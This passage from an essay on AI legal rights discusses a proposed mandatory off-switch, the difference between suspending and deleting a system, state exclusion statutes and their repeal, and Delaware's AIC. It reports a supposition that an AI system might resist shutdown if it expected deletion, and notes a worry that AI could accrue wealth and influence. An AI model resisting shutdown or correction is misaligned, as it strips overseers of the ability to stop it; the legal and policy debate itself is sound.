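### Rights and the off-switch

Some prominent opponents of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that a system with rights would be harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could allow a mandatory off-switch even if it treated AI systems as natural persons with a right to continue existing. They do not propose such rights for today's systems, and they accept that it may be better to ban building systems advanced enough to raise the question.

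Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. Courts regularly balance one person's rights against the safety of others, and they let the state detain people under fair procedures. Suspending an AI system while storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its current state would be comparable to detention, because someone could restart it. Deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon think suspension would be enough in almost every situation where safety was at stake. They add that a system might cooperate with being switched off if it had legal protection, but might resist if it expected deletion.

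The legal part of this argument is persuasive but incomplete. An endless suspension would have much the same effect as deletion, so a court would eventually have to decide how long a suspension could last and who would pay for the storage. The claim about cooperation depends on how future systems behave, so legal doctrine cannot settle it.

An off-switch also does not address Hoel and Aguirre's main worry. It protects people from a system that becomes dangerous, but an AI system could gain wealth and influence through lawful contracts without giving officials a reason to suspend it. A legislature could respond by withholding particular rights. AI Frontiers suggests narrow bans, for example on voting or access to bank accounts, instead of a ban on every kind of legal status. This fits Kurki's view of personhood as a bundle, and it would make lawmakers decide which rights worried them.

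### Which is easier to undo

An exclusion statute is harder to undo than the court rulings it resembles, even though any later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. Either the Supreme Court or Congress could still undo *Thaler v. Vidal* and *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but only the legislature can undo an exclusion statute, unless a court finds it unconstitutional.

Repeal would also be politically awkward. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2, and the study summarised in *can ai be conscious in ohio* found almost no organised opposition to such bills. A legislator who wanted to repeal such a law would have to vote for what opponents would call rights for robots. In practice, these laws will last until somebody has a strong reason to reopen the question, though Rost goes too far in writing that they close it "permanently".

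He proposes two remedies. One is a sunset clause, under which the ban would expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it. The other would require legislators to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the evidence had materially changed. Britain did something similar for animals by setting up a standing committee to advise on their sentience.

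The sponsors would give up little by adding a sunset clause, because the ban would have its full effect until it expired, and companies could not blame their software during that time. But AI companies would know years in advance when to lobby for a liability shield. A review without automatic expiry would avoid that problem, since the ban would remain in force while legislators considered the evidence, though they might end up doing nothing.

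Rost also fears that officials and researchers will treat the question as settled. He compares the exclusion laws to a 1996 restriction on using federal money to promote gun control, after which funding for gun violence research fell by 96%. The comparison is weak, as he partly concedes, because the 1996 law threatened researchers' budgets and the exclusion laws do not.

A court may undo Utah's law first. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the cases for Tommy and Happy, has challenged it, arguing that the legislature intruded on the courts' powers. The case was pending in spring 2026. The organisation is concerned with animals, but the same sentence of the statute also bars recognition of AI. A ruling that the legislature cannot tell judges whom to recognise as a person would probably remove both bans and reopen a possible route to legal status for AI systems.

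Delaware's draft has an expiry date, so the AIC would disappear unless legislators acted. The exclusion laws have no such date, and Utah's ban will continue if legislators do nothing. The draft also reserves the legislature's power to amend or repeal the act at any time. American states began adding such clauses to company charters after the Supreme Court held, in an 1819 case about Dartmouth College, that a charter was a contract a state could not rewrite.

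The AIC may outlast the trial's expiry date, because by then companies would have contracts running through their AICs and the state would be collecting fees. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that the state wants to make the AIC part of its permanent law if the tests go well, and she described a new type of company as "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".
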